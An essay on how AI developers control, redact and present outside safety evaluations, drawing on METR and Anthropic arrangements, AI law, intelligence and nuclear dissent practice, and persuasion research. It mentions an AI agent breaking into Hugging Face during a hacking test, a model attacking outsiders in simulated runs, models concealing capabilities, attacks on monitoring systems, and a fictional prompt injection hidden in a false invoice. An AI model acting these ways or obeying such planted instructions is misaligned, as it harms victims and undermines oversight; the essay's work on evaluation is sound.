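A company that chooses its own reviewer can also influence the review without editing it, by picking someone inexperienced or likely to be lenient. Payment is a more familiar concern. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but it does accept model access and free tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026, so METR could probably do without one company's free tokens. Losing access would be much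 harder, because donors can't provide an unreleased model.

The remaining controls apply to the text. Suppose an evaluator stages 100 attacks on a company's monitoring system and the system misses 30, all because of a fault in one piece of software. A confidentiality agreement may prevent her from naming the software, but most readers lose little without the name. If the company can redact any non-public fact, it can also remove "30 of 100", and she will have to write that the system missed "many" attacks. If it can approve the text, it can block publication until she changes "many" to "some". If it can withdraw from the exercise, there may be no report.

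### Company approval

Some of METR's earlier agreements had the stricter terms, requiring it to submit evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. METR's August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 came out after such a review. When a reader asked what had changed, Lucas Sato of METR replied that METR had redacted details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on August 1. Sato said that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

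He also thought it reasonable for a company to review a public document that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That is fair unless someone, such as a company or a journalist, cites the report as an outside check on a model's safety. Readers then have good reason to care who approved the wording. If METR left anything out of its draft because it expected OpenAI to object, Sato's list could not include it.

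### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR obtained better terms for the report it published in May 2026. The four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before publication as a courtesy and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

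The companies could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged to readers that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note. Readers therefore depend on METR's judgment of what was relevant.

Each company could also leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Silent exits can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten developers join an exercise and the evaluator finds serious faults at three of them. If two of those three leave, the public report will cover eight developers, and the share with serious faults will fall from 30 to 12.5 per cent. There is no evidence that any company left METR's pilot, but the terms would have kept a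 departure out of the report. METR allowed silent exits because it wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and a stricter rule might have left it with fewer participants or none.

METR also held back on its own initiative. It sometimes omitted an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and was fairly reluctant to contest redactions. Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is ordinary good editing. Avoiding comparisons does more harm, since a customer or regulator might reasonably want to know which company had the worst monitoring. No contract can entirely prevent such restraint, because even an evaluator with full control of its text will want to keep its access for future evaluations.

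METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the result of its pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. In the assessment, METR had written that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Both statements may well be true, since there had been very little to compare the assessment with.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

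The Frontier Risk Report's terms applied to one exercise, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets standing rules for outside reviews of its risk reports. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

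A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the board, the Responsible Scaling Officer (who is in charge of carrying out the policy) or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each judge whether a report is significantly redacted. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors.

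Outside review is required only when the model is highly capable and the report is heavily redacted. Anthropic could publish an unredacted report on a highly capable model without outside review, presumably because everyone could then check it. It could also publish a heavily redacted report on a less capable model without review, which is harder to defend because readers cannot check the evidence that the model is less capable.

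The Trust can fill that gap by requesting an external review and approving the choice of reviewers, powers it gained in an April revision, according to Anthropic (2026). However, such a review may be private. The blogger thezvi noted that the Trust had not requested one for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway and published its reviews on October 20 and November 5, so Anthropic appears to have gone further than its policy required.

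Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants to avoid any team that relies "entirely" on continued work with AI companies for its income and standing. A firm that earned 90 per cent of its income from AI developers would satisfy the literal wording, so the protection depends largely on how strictly the Trust uses its veto.

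In a mandatory review, the reviewers see far more than the public. Anthropic may withhold from them only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and may not withhold information just because it is sensitive. It may divide a report among reviewers with different expertise, as long as at least one of them sees each section. This makes sense for a report that covers both biology and computer security, but if no reviewer sees both sections, they could all miss a mistake in how the two fit together.

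The reviewers have to cover the three points that METR graded in its reviews (information, reasoning and agreement) and recommend ways to reduce the risks further. They also assess whether the stated reasons for redactions are sound, whether Anthropic has reasonably balanced those reasons against the public's interest in transparency, and whether any redacted passage is relevant to their own disagreements with the report. The last assessment is especially useful because readers otherwise cannot know whether a disagreement depends on redacted material.

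Anthropic asks the reviewers to put their findings in a public report. They may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they are otherwise free to publish, and they can complain about how Anthropic treated them during the review. The policy has no procedure for settling disputes over what counts as confidential. If a reviewer thought a model's size was essential to her argument, she apparently still could not disclose it.

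Under Anthropic's current timetable, an outside reviewer may find a serious flaw after the company has already acted. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and decide what to do about the model, and then the board and the Trust receive the report. The reviewers get it at about the same time as the board, and Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but does not yet require this.

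An employee's dissent, by contrast, can influence the decision without the public learning of it. Anthropic collects internal feedback on a draft and sends it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they decide, and the board and the Trust see it afterwards. Anthropic has no duty to publish this feedback, although it did publish an internal critique in the 2025 pilot.

Anthropic must also share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, so they can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Until July, the policy required the company to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed the group because the company had grown and some of the information was sensitive.

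### Evidence that never appears in the report

A reviewer can assess a redaction only if they can see the text that was removed. For its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) received a version that included five passages missing from the public one, and judged whether Anthropic had labelled each omission correctly and had a good reason for it. In the 2025 pilot, METR (2025) had found the redactions justified on balance.

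Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in the report on automated research that METR reviewed in May, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Yet the report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and the staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left the underlying material out.

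A company can therefore publish a report with no redactions while keeping most of its evidence private. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose whenever a redaction was made, but this would not reveal evidence that the drafters never put in the report. Reviewers would do better to ask whether an outsider could check the main claims from the published text, regardless of how information came to be missing.

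### METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026

In its next large exercise, METR had more access but less freedom to share its findings. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it published the results on November 5. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, also with great uncertainty.

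Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of the process. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, and surveys of its staff. METR conducted about 15 interviews within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The cuts included METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

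Zvi writes that Anthropic could redact "anything" in the report. Infobae describes a narrower right, covering non-public information, and METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. This is much better than what readers of the 2002 White Paper on Iraq had, since they weren't told that dissents had been left out. But readers of METR's report still can't judge the quality of the redacted evidence, even if they know that a conclusion depends on it.

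METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the data, Infobae reported. This makes the evidence especially valuable, because another researcher might read it differently.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

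The second reason is serious and would apply even if Anthropic had no commercial competitors. But the same redaction serves both purposes, and the company that benefits from secrecy decides how much is necessary. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. A third party could read the full text and judge whether each cut was needed. Zvi endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee could then read the evidence in private, much as the intelligence committees read classified estimates.

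METR did publish a conclusion unwelcome to Anthropic. After comparing public and private versions of the company's August risk report with other non-public data, METR said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates, including the size of the understatement.

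The findings also affect whether Anthropic must seek an outside review of its next risk report. A model can qualify as "highly capable" under the policy if AI progress reaches double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, in a way that seems likely to produce further acceleration. METR's estimate of about two is almost exactly at the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

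Anthropic could reasonably disagree. METR acknowledged that the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case doubling it would be less dramatic. But under the policy, Anthropic's own conclusion determines whether it must obtain a review. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its analysis of where it stood.

| Arrangement | Company's power over the evaluator's text | What readers learn about removals |
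|---|---|---|
| METR's GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | Review before publication | The general subjects, from a METR employee's reply to a question |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redaction of non-public facts, and silent exit | A note where METR considered the removal highly relevant |
| Mandatory review under Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Confidentiality obligations, but no right of approval | The reviewer's opinion of Anthropic's redactions to its own report |
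| METR's investigation of Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | That Anthropic removed evidence, and whether findings depended on it |

### Incident reports and embedded evaluators

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. On August 26, OpenAI, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research published separate reports on the break-in. This meant METR and Redwood did not have to fit their findings into OpenAI's account, and readers could compare all three.

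METR's *Featured Research* lists its investigation of the incident as a "partnership". The same label appears beside the GPT-5 evaluation, which OpenAI reviewed before publication, and the Frontier Risk Report, over which no company had approval power. Readers can learn from the label that the company cooperated, but not what the company could remove. A short statement of the publication terms would be more useful.

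In September, Anthropic committed to "embedded" evaluators, people from other organisations who work inside the company, and OpenAI agreed to match the commitment. In *AI #195*, Zvi described the evaluators OpenAI had announced by November 19 as "somewhat embedded", and in *AI #197*, in early December, he wrote that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of embedded evaluator. McCandlish said that METR's investigation of Anthropic was separate from Anthropic's pledge and had begun well before it.

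Some evidence suggests that working inside a company helps. METR has taken part in two similar three-week exercises that an outsider with only the public product could not have run. In the first, a METR employee attacked some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March. The second, carried out at OpenAI with a Redwood employee, also found new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results in October.

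But embedding evaluators in a company does not give them a right to publish. An embedded evaluator sees more secrets than a visitor does, so the company has more reason to demand confidentiality. The most important terms for making the pledges useful to the public would let evaluators publish their conclusions without approval, and announce that they have left or that the company has restricted their access. If evaluators could not make such announcements, a company could end an awkward evaluation as quietly as it could have left METR's pilot.

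### What the law requires

Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's SB 53 gives third parties that authority or gives the public a right to read a disagreeing evaluator's text.

The EU code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They must include any available reports from independent external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publication. Including a report does not mean that the developer endorses it, much as an intelligence estimate can contain a dissent that most agencies reject. Developers have to publish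 only a summary of their own report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore receive a critical evaluation in full that the public does not see.

Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers of frontier models that release a new model must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. They do not have to publish the evaluators' reports or summarise the evaluators' objections separately. A developer could comply by writing that an outside organisation had tested the model for three weeks, even if that organisation had advised against releasing it. The developer could not safely claim that the organisation had approved the release, because the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

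Developers may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This preserves evidence for a later investigation, but the requirement covers only what the developer removed from its own published documents. It would not necessarily preserve an evaluator's critical report that was never part of them.

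## Should adversarial AI evaluations be labelled and kept apart?

A developer that reports an outsider's worst result has to decide whether to label it, by stating who produced it and what the test was for, and whether to put it in a separate document. Governments and AI developers have tried all four combinations of these choices, though people who want to "keep red-team findings apart" often treat them as one decision.

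| | In the main document | In a separate document |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | Apollo's advice against releasing an early Claude Opus 4, in Anthropic's system card | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
| Unlabelled | "Some believe", in the 2002 White Paper on Iraq | The Pentagon's 2002 briefing on Iraq and al-Qaeda |

Labels for adversarial findings should say exactly what the testers did. The best objection to labels is that they give readers an excuse to ignore findings. A manager who sees "red team" above a finding may assume the testers were playing a part and skip it, and the experiments on assigned dissent suggest that people take an assigned critic less seriously. A more exact label, such as "Testers made the agent send money to a stranger", is much harder to dismiss than "red-team exercise". It is less clear whether the findings should also be kept apart.

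### The case for keeping them apart

If a worst-case result and a typical one appear in the same table, readers will compare them. Someone who sees that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 0.063 per cent of OpenAI's coding tasks and 12 per cent of AISI's runs could easily think one of the numbers is wrong. A separate document for the worst-case result gives the tester room to explain how she chose the scenarios before she reports the rate.

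Separation also makes clear who is responsible for the conclusion, which matters because someone has to decide whether to release the model. If a report merges the work of four organisations, the developer can later blame an evaluator for a bad sentence, and the evaluator can reply that the developer chose the wording. General Graham's labelled annex would have had the same advantage, because the agencies would have been responsible for the estimate but not for the annex.

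Finally, a separate document lets critics state their findings in their own words. METR called Anthropic's evidence on automated research "inadequate to establish" the company's conclusion. A company summarising METR's review might have written that METR suggested further evidence, which would have been true but much less useful.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes nearly full separation, with outside experts writing an entire opposing document. Anthropic and METR have come closest to doing this.

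The argument about wording is the strongest of these, because a critic whose words the developer paraphrases has no way to correct the paraphrase inside the developer's document. The other problems can be remedied there. A good label and a sentence of explanation can prevent most confusion between worst cases and estimates, and a developer can sign its own conclusion even when other people's findings appear beside it.

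### The case for putting them in the main report

A dissenting intelligence agency usually offers an opinion about something nobody can check, such as a foreign leader's plans, but an AI tester can give the developer the steps to repeat a failure. Printing the tester's result under "alternative views" would understate it. US analytic standards also support including such results in the main assessment, since they call for ordinary intelligence reports to acknowledge contrary information.

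Many safety conclusions also depend on red-team work. Clymer and colleagues describe an "inability argument", in which a developer claims that its model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. A red team lists the ways someone might use the model to cause one. The team then designs safer "proxy tasks", such as answering questions about bioweapon development, that the model would have to master before it could do the dangerous task. The developer trains the model on demonstrations of the proxy tasks and checks that it still fails them. The developer must also argue that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as real attackers would be.

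In an argument like this, the official conclusion depends on the red team's failures, so a developer cannot reasonably rely on them in the main report and put the red team's successes in an annex. One success can also outweigh hundreds of failures. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can show that a model has a dangerous capability by demonstrating it, but a model that fails to show one may only have needed a better prompt, or may have concealed what it can do.

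Some readers never open the annex. President Bush reportedly did not read the footnotes of the 2002 Iraq estimate, and a customer choosing an AI agent has even less reason to look for a second document from an organisation she may not have heard of.

OpenAI's system cards are the nearest working example of integration, since they report outside testers' results alongside the company's own. The main weakness of this approach is that the company decides how prominent each result will be. For example, OpenAI left AISI's finding out of the Astra card's overview.

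Astra's attacks in AISI's simulation are a fact, but whether they meant that OpenAI should have delayed the release is a judgment on which sensible people could disagree. An evaluation report should include the reproducible results with the rest of the evidence and attribute the judgment about their importance to whoever made it, as it would with a dissent.

### Separate authors and a shared summary

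The arguments for separating adversarial evaluations and for integrating them are compatible. An evaluator can write and publish her own report, while the developer cites each material finding, along with the developer's reply, in the summary of the main report. Anthropic did much of this with Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4.

After the overview's claim that Astra was "better aligned" than its predecessor, OpenAI could have briefly added that AISI had seen Astra attack outsiders in 12 per cent of simulated runs, and given its reasons for thinking the claim still held. People who read only the overview would then have seen AISI's result and known that it was not OpenAI's conclusion.

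"Material" is hard to define, and a developer that decides which findings qualify has the same discretion as intelligence drafters who decide whether a colleague's disagreement is "significant". A finding could reasonably count as material if it contradicts a sentence in the summary or might change someone's decision about releasing or using the model. The evaluator should apply that test first, since the developer has more to lose.

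An evaluator might nominate everything she found, or choose the most dramatic result over the most important one. A limit of perhaps three findings per evaluator would control the length, but it wouldn't stop her from choosing the dramatic ones. The developer would also have the last word in its own summary. It could let the evaluator add a sentence if the developer's reply got a fact wrong, but the exchange has to end at some point, and she can continue it in her own report.

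Some findings come out after a system card is published, as AISI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol did, but the developer can add them when it revises the card.

### How far the intelligence comparison holds

An AI developer earns money from the model whose safety it is assessing, and it can lose customers if it delays the release. The CIA has no such commercial stake in the countries it assesses. Intelligence agencies do have other interests, including their budgets and their relations with the president, but a dissenting agency usually belongs to a different department with a different chief, while a sceptical employee of a developer may work for the person who wants to release the model.

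Few developers have published commitments that would do much to protect an internal critic. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety policies against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Seven scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75 per cent. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised. Still, developers' commercial interests make the case for separately written criticism stronger in AI than in intelligence.

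AI evaluation also has no equivalent of the coordination between agencies that gives each a chance to object to an intelligence estimate. When a system card contains no outside criticism, the reader therefore cannot infer that outsiders had a chance to object and did not use it. Perhaps no outsider tested the relevant behaviour, or the only one who did had three days. A developer should state which of its main conclusions no outsider has tested.

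Checking Team B's claims about Soviet missiles took years, but an AI developer can often repeat a tester's attack within hours. Once it has done so, the tester's motives and reputation hardly matter in judging whether the attack works.

Testers need to record enough detail for developers to fix the flaws they find. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. The same model may behave differently on a company's website than inside another firm's coding tool. Yet most of the reporting systems in the researchers' survey asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields.

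An outsider may also be unable to repeat a test without the developer's help. To repeat AISI's test of Astra, for example, an outsider would need OpenAI to turn off the cyber classifiers. If a developer withdraws an old version, only the developer can check findings about it. Even if an attack is repeatable, any claim about how often real attackers will use it is a forecast. For forecasts, the intelligence practice of naming dissenters and printing their reasons is still a good model.

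### Do readers remember a label?

A label helps only if readers still connect it with the finding when they make a decision, which may be weeks later. During the Second World War, researchers found that an army propaganda film had changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They suspected that the soldiers had forgotten why they distrusted the film but remembered its content. Psychologists call this delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect.

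Later experiments suggested a slightly different explanation, that people could still name the unreliable source when asked but no longer thought of it when they thought about the subject. If so, a reader of a safety report could remember that a red team existed and still treat its 29 per cent as a normal failure rate.

*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) called the effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". In its experiments, the effect appeared mostly when participants learned of the reason for distrust after the message rather than before it.

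Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. When people had received a reason to distrust a message, their agreement with it later rose by an average of 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.15. This is a tiny effect, less than two points on an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 20 points.

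Some effects were larger than the average. In one 1978 experiment, agreement later rose by 0.44 standard deviations when a disclaimer followed a message about a four-day working week, but it did not rise for a message about traffic lights. Kumkale and Albarracín found that the effect was stronger when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had made a strong first impression, when readers were better able or more motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for distrust came last.

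Those conditions could easily apply to a safety report. An engineer who closely reads a striking red-team result and finds the caveat in a note at the end is the kind of reader most likely to remember the result without the caveat. But most of the participants were American students reading about subjects that did not affect them, and the groups given a reason for distrust averaged only 27 people. The two measurements were typically a little over two weeks apart.

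Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit Warnings Reduce but Do Not Eliminate the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, studied the related problem of people continuing to use a claim after learning that it is false. They gave 125 psychology students 14 short statements about a minibus accident. The fourth described the passengers as elderly, and for most of the students, the eleventh corrected this. After 15 minutes on another task, the students answered questions such as why it had been difficult to get people out of the bus, and a scorer counted the answers that relied on the passengers' age.

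| What the students received | Average number of references to old age |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06 |
| A correction | 4.04 |
| A correction, and a general warning that reported facts sometimes go unchecked | 3.36 |
| A correction, and a specific warning that explained the effect with examples | 2.12 |
| A correction with a replacement fact (the passengers were college hockey players) | 2.22 |

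The difference between no correction and a plain correction could have been chance, and so could the further improvement from the general warning. But the published statistics imply that the specific warning reduced references to old age by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with the correction alone, which psychologists would normally consider a large effect.

In a second experiment, the researchers combined the specific warning with the replacement fact. The average fell to 1.04, compared with 4.64 for students who received the warning but no correction. Even then, 17 of 42 students relied on the false claim at least once. Among the last 17 students tested, some said they did not believe the correction or were unsure about it, but they used the false claim no more often than those who believed it.

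Many caveats in AI reports resemble the general warning. "These results may not reflect real-world use" is true of nearly every test, and readers soon learn to ignore it. A specific label would state that the testers chose scenarios in which earlier attacks had succeeded, and that the result should not be read as a rate for ordinary use. Giving a replacement figure may matter just as much, because a reader who learns only that 29 per cent is not the normal rate has no other number to remember. The developer should print its best estimate for ordinary use beside the test result, or state that it has none.

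The evidence is less clear on where the label should go. Research on the sleeper effect supports putting it first. But *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* found that correcting people afterwards worked better than warning them beforehand, although both helped. Developers can easily put a short label both before and after the result, so they do not have to wait for psychologists to resolve the question.

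None of these experiments tested an AI safety report, and the comparison is imperfect. The claim that the minibus passengers were elderly was false, so the students should have ignored it completely. A red-team result is true, but readers should rely on it only for some purposes, which is harder to remember than a simple correction. The students also saw every correction, whereas many people who heard about the CIA memo leaked in 2010 saw only a headline and would have missed any label inside the memo.

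### A safety case and a risk case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. This division lets critics state exactly what they dispute. For example, a tester who breaks a model with its safeguards off has a serious objection to a safety case that the model would be harmless anywhere, but may have none to a case that covers only the product with its safeguards on. According to the paper, writing the argument out also helps developers and third parties spot its weaknesses.

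Clymer and colleagues thought this was not enough. They cited the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who warned that a safety argument may omit an important danger and its assessors may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave had a similar concern after investigating the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that assessors would concentrate on what might fail.

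Clymer and colleagues would have the developer write a safety case and a competent group of outside experts write a risk case. A regulator or other assessor would decide after reading both. They compared this to putting the AI system "on trial". Ideally the two sides would answer each other several times and meet in person, as at the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, where outside experts discuss a product and vote. Regulators could pay for the risk case so that at least as much expert effort went into it as into the safety case.

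The case for risk needs funding so that the two sides are evenly matched. Team B had an advantage in its debate because its opponents were relatively junior. In AI, the developer would normally have more staff and far better access to the model, so an unfunded team arguing the case for risk would be at a disadvantage.

An independent assessor also needs to judge the safety case and the risk case. Under today's voluntary policies, the developer writes the safety case and then decides whether it is good enough, so it could also choose whether to answer a risk case or ignore it.

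METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to a risk case in current practice, but METR gives its own view instead of arguing an assigned side. In 2025 it agreed with most of Anthropic's claims, which someone assigned to argue against them would not have done. A sincere review is the better guide to whether a conclusion is right, but an assigned risk case may be better at finding a danger that everyone has overlooked, because its writers have no reason to stop looking once they are fairly satisfied. A regulator that commissions a risk case should ask its writers to state separately how likely they think their worst case is.

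### The US nuclear regulator's differing views

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its employees a formal way to object to a draft and another to object to a settled position. Unlike the intelligence agencies' dissents, these objections come from individuals.

The NRC (2020) calls the first process non-concurrence. An employee who disagrees with a draft tries to resolve the matter informally and, if that fails, fills in a form. Colleagues who review the draft afterwards must read the form. If the draft goes to the agency's executive director or the commissioners, the form must go with it as an enclosure. The official who signs the document decides whether its text mentions the objection.

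The decision-maker therefore receives the critic's own words, which is more than most AI developers promise. But this doesn't solve the annex problem, because a busy commissioner who skips the enclosure may not learn of the disagreement. The public may not learn of it either, because managers consider releasing the form only if the employee asks, and they may redact it.

Objections to settled positions go through the Differing Professional Opinion program, which is also open to contractors. The NRC (2023) requires a panel of employees who know the subject to review the objection. A senior manager must then give the objector a decision and the reasons for it, and the objector can appeal to the executive director or the commissioners. AI developers could usefully copy the duty to give reasons. Anthropic did not say which of its reviewers' concerns it rejected in 2025, whereas an NRC manager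 would have had to tell the objector.

The main difficulty is time. The NRC aims to decide within 135 business days and to settle an appeal within another 77, which adds up to more than ten months. If someone had filed an objection about GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under the same timetable, a decision would have been due around the end of the year, months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, recommended that the NRC speed up the process, let people settle objections without escalating them, and match the effort to the safety significance of the issue. An AI developer would need a similar rule, and any objection that could stop a release would need an answer within days.

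Employees who have a right to object may still be afraid to use it. The NRC revised both processes partly in response to a 2018 study of reprisals against employees who had raised concerns. Its rules prohibit reprisals by managers and colleagues, and managers may not blame an objector for delaying a document. The rule against blame would be particularly valuable at a company trying to meet a launch date.

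The NRC is a regulator, though, so its employees disagree about a reactor that someone else owns. The closest equivalent in AI is a government institute such as AISI, whose staff may disagree among themselves about a company's model. A developer is more like the company that owns the reactor. It could adopt the NRC's form and deadlines, but the manager who answered the objection would still work for the company that wanted to sell the product.

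### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of independent experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes disagreements in the main text without naming the people on each side. The January 2025 edition, for example, reports that some experts thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI in the next several years, some thought it likely, and others considered the chance modest but serious enough to deserve attention.

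This full integration suits a survey of a whole field, where thousands of researchers have views on the question, too many to list usefully by name. Readers see that the experts are divided before they can mistake any one forecast for a consensus.

When the tester and the model version can be identified, a report of an adversarial finding should name both. A sentence such as "Some evaluators found the safeguards inadequate" repeats the vague attribution of the 2002 White Paper, and a reader could not tell whether the evaluators had spent an hour on the public product or three weeks inside the company.

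### An invented finding as a labelled entry

The entry below is fictional. Calder, an AI developer, sells an agent that pays invoices. Calder concludes in its safety report that the agent can pay amounts under £500 without human approval. Harbour Lab, an outside evaluator, disagrees.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author | Harbour Lab, under contract to Calder. Calder checked this entry for confidential information but had no right to approve it. The testers believe the conclusion below. |
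| Task set | 40 invoice-paying tasks, chosen because earlier Calder models had failed at similar ones. Each included a false invoice with hidden instructions to pay an attacker. |
| System version | Calder-3, snapshot of 4 March, reached through Calder's programming interface. Calder released a later version on 2 April. |
| Safeguards | The model's own refusals were on. The filter that checks new bank details was off. |
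| Effort | 25 attempts at each task, or 1,000 in all, by two testers over ten days. They saw each response and revised the next attempt. |
| Result | The agent paid the attacker in 30 of 1,000 attempts (3 per cent), and at least once in 12 of the 40 tasks (30 per cent). |
| Bearing on the official conclusion | Harbour Lab disputes that the agent can safely pay invoices under £500 without approval, because an attacker can keep sending them. The test does not show how often this would happen with ordinary invoices. |
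| Reply | Calder accepts the result. It repeated the 30 successful attacks on the released version with the filter on, and three worked. It maintains its conclusion because it limits each account to £500 of unapproved payments a day. |

Calder would then put a shorter version in the summary of its own report: "With the bank-details filter off, Harbour Lab made the agent pay an attacker in 12 of 40 selected tasks. Three of its 30 successful attacks still worked on the released version with the filter on. Harbour Lab thinks the agent should need approval to pay any invoice. We disagree because we limit unapproved payments to £500 a day for each account."

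A reader needs the row on effort to reconcile 3 per cent with 30 per cent, since the first is the success rate per attempt and the second is the share of tasks in which at least one of 25 attempts succeeded. Calder could not have repeated the attacks without knowing the version and the safeguards, and a customer would need the same details to tell whether the attacks applied to the product she was buying.

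The reply also needs careful reading. Harbour Lab designed its attacks with the filter off, so none of them tried to get past it, and an attacker who knew about the filter might succeed more often than three times in 30. Harbour Lab could add a sentence saying so. Calder's daily limit does offer protection, but how much depends on the number of accounts a customer has. A shop with one account risks £500 a day and may accept that. A company with 200 accounts could lose £100,000 in a day to a single invoice that works, and should probably keep a person in charge of approving payments.
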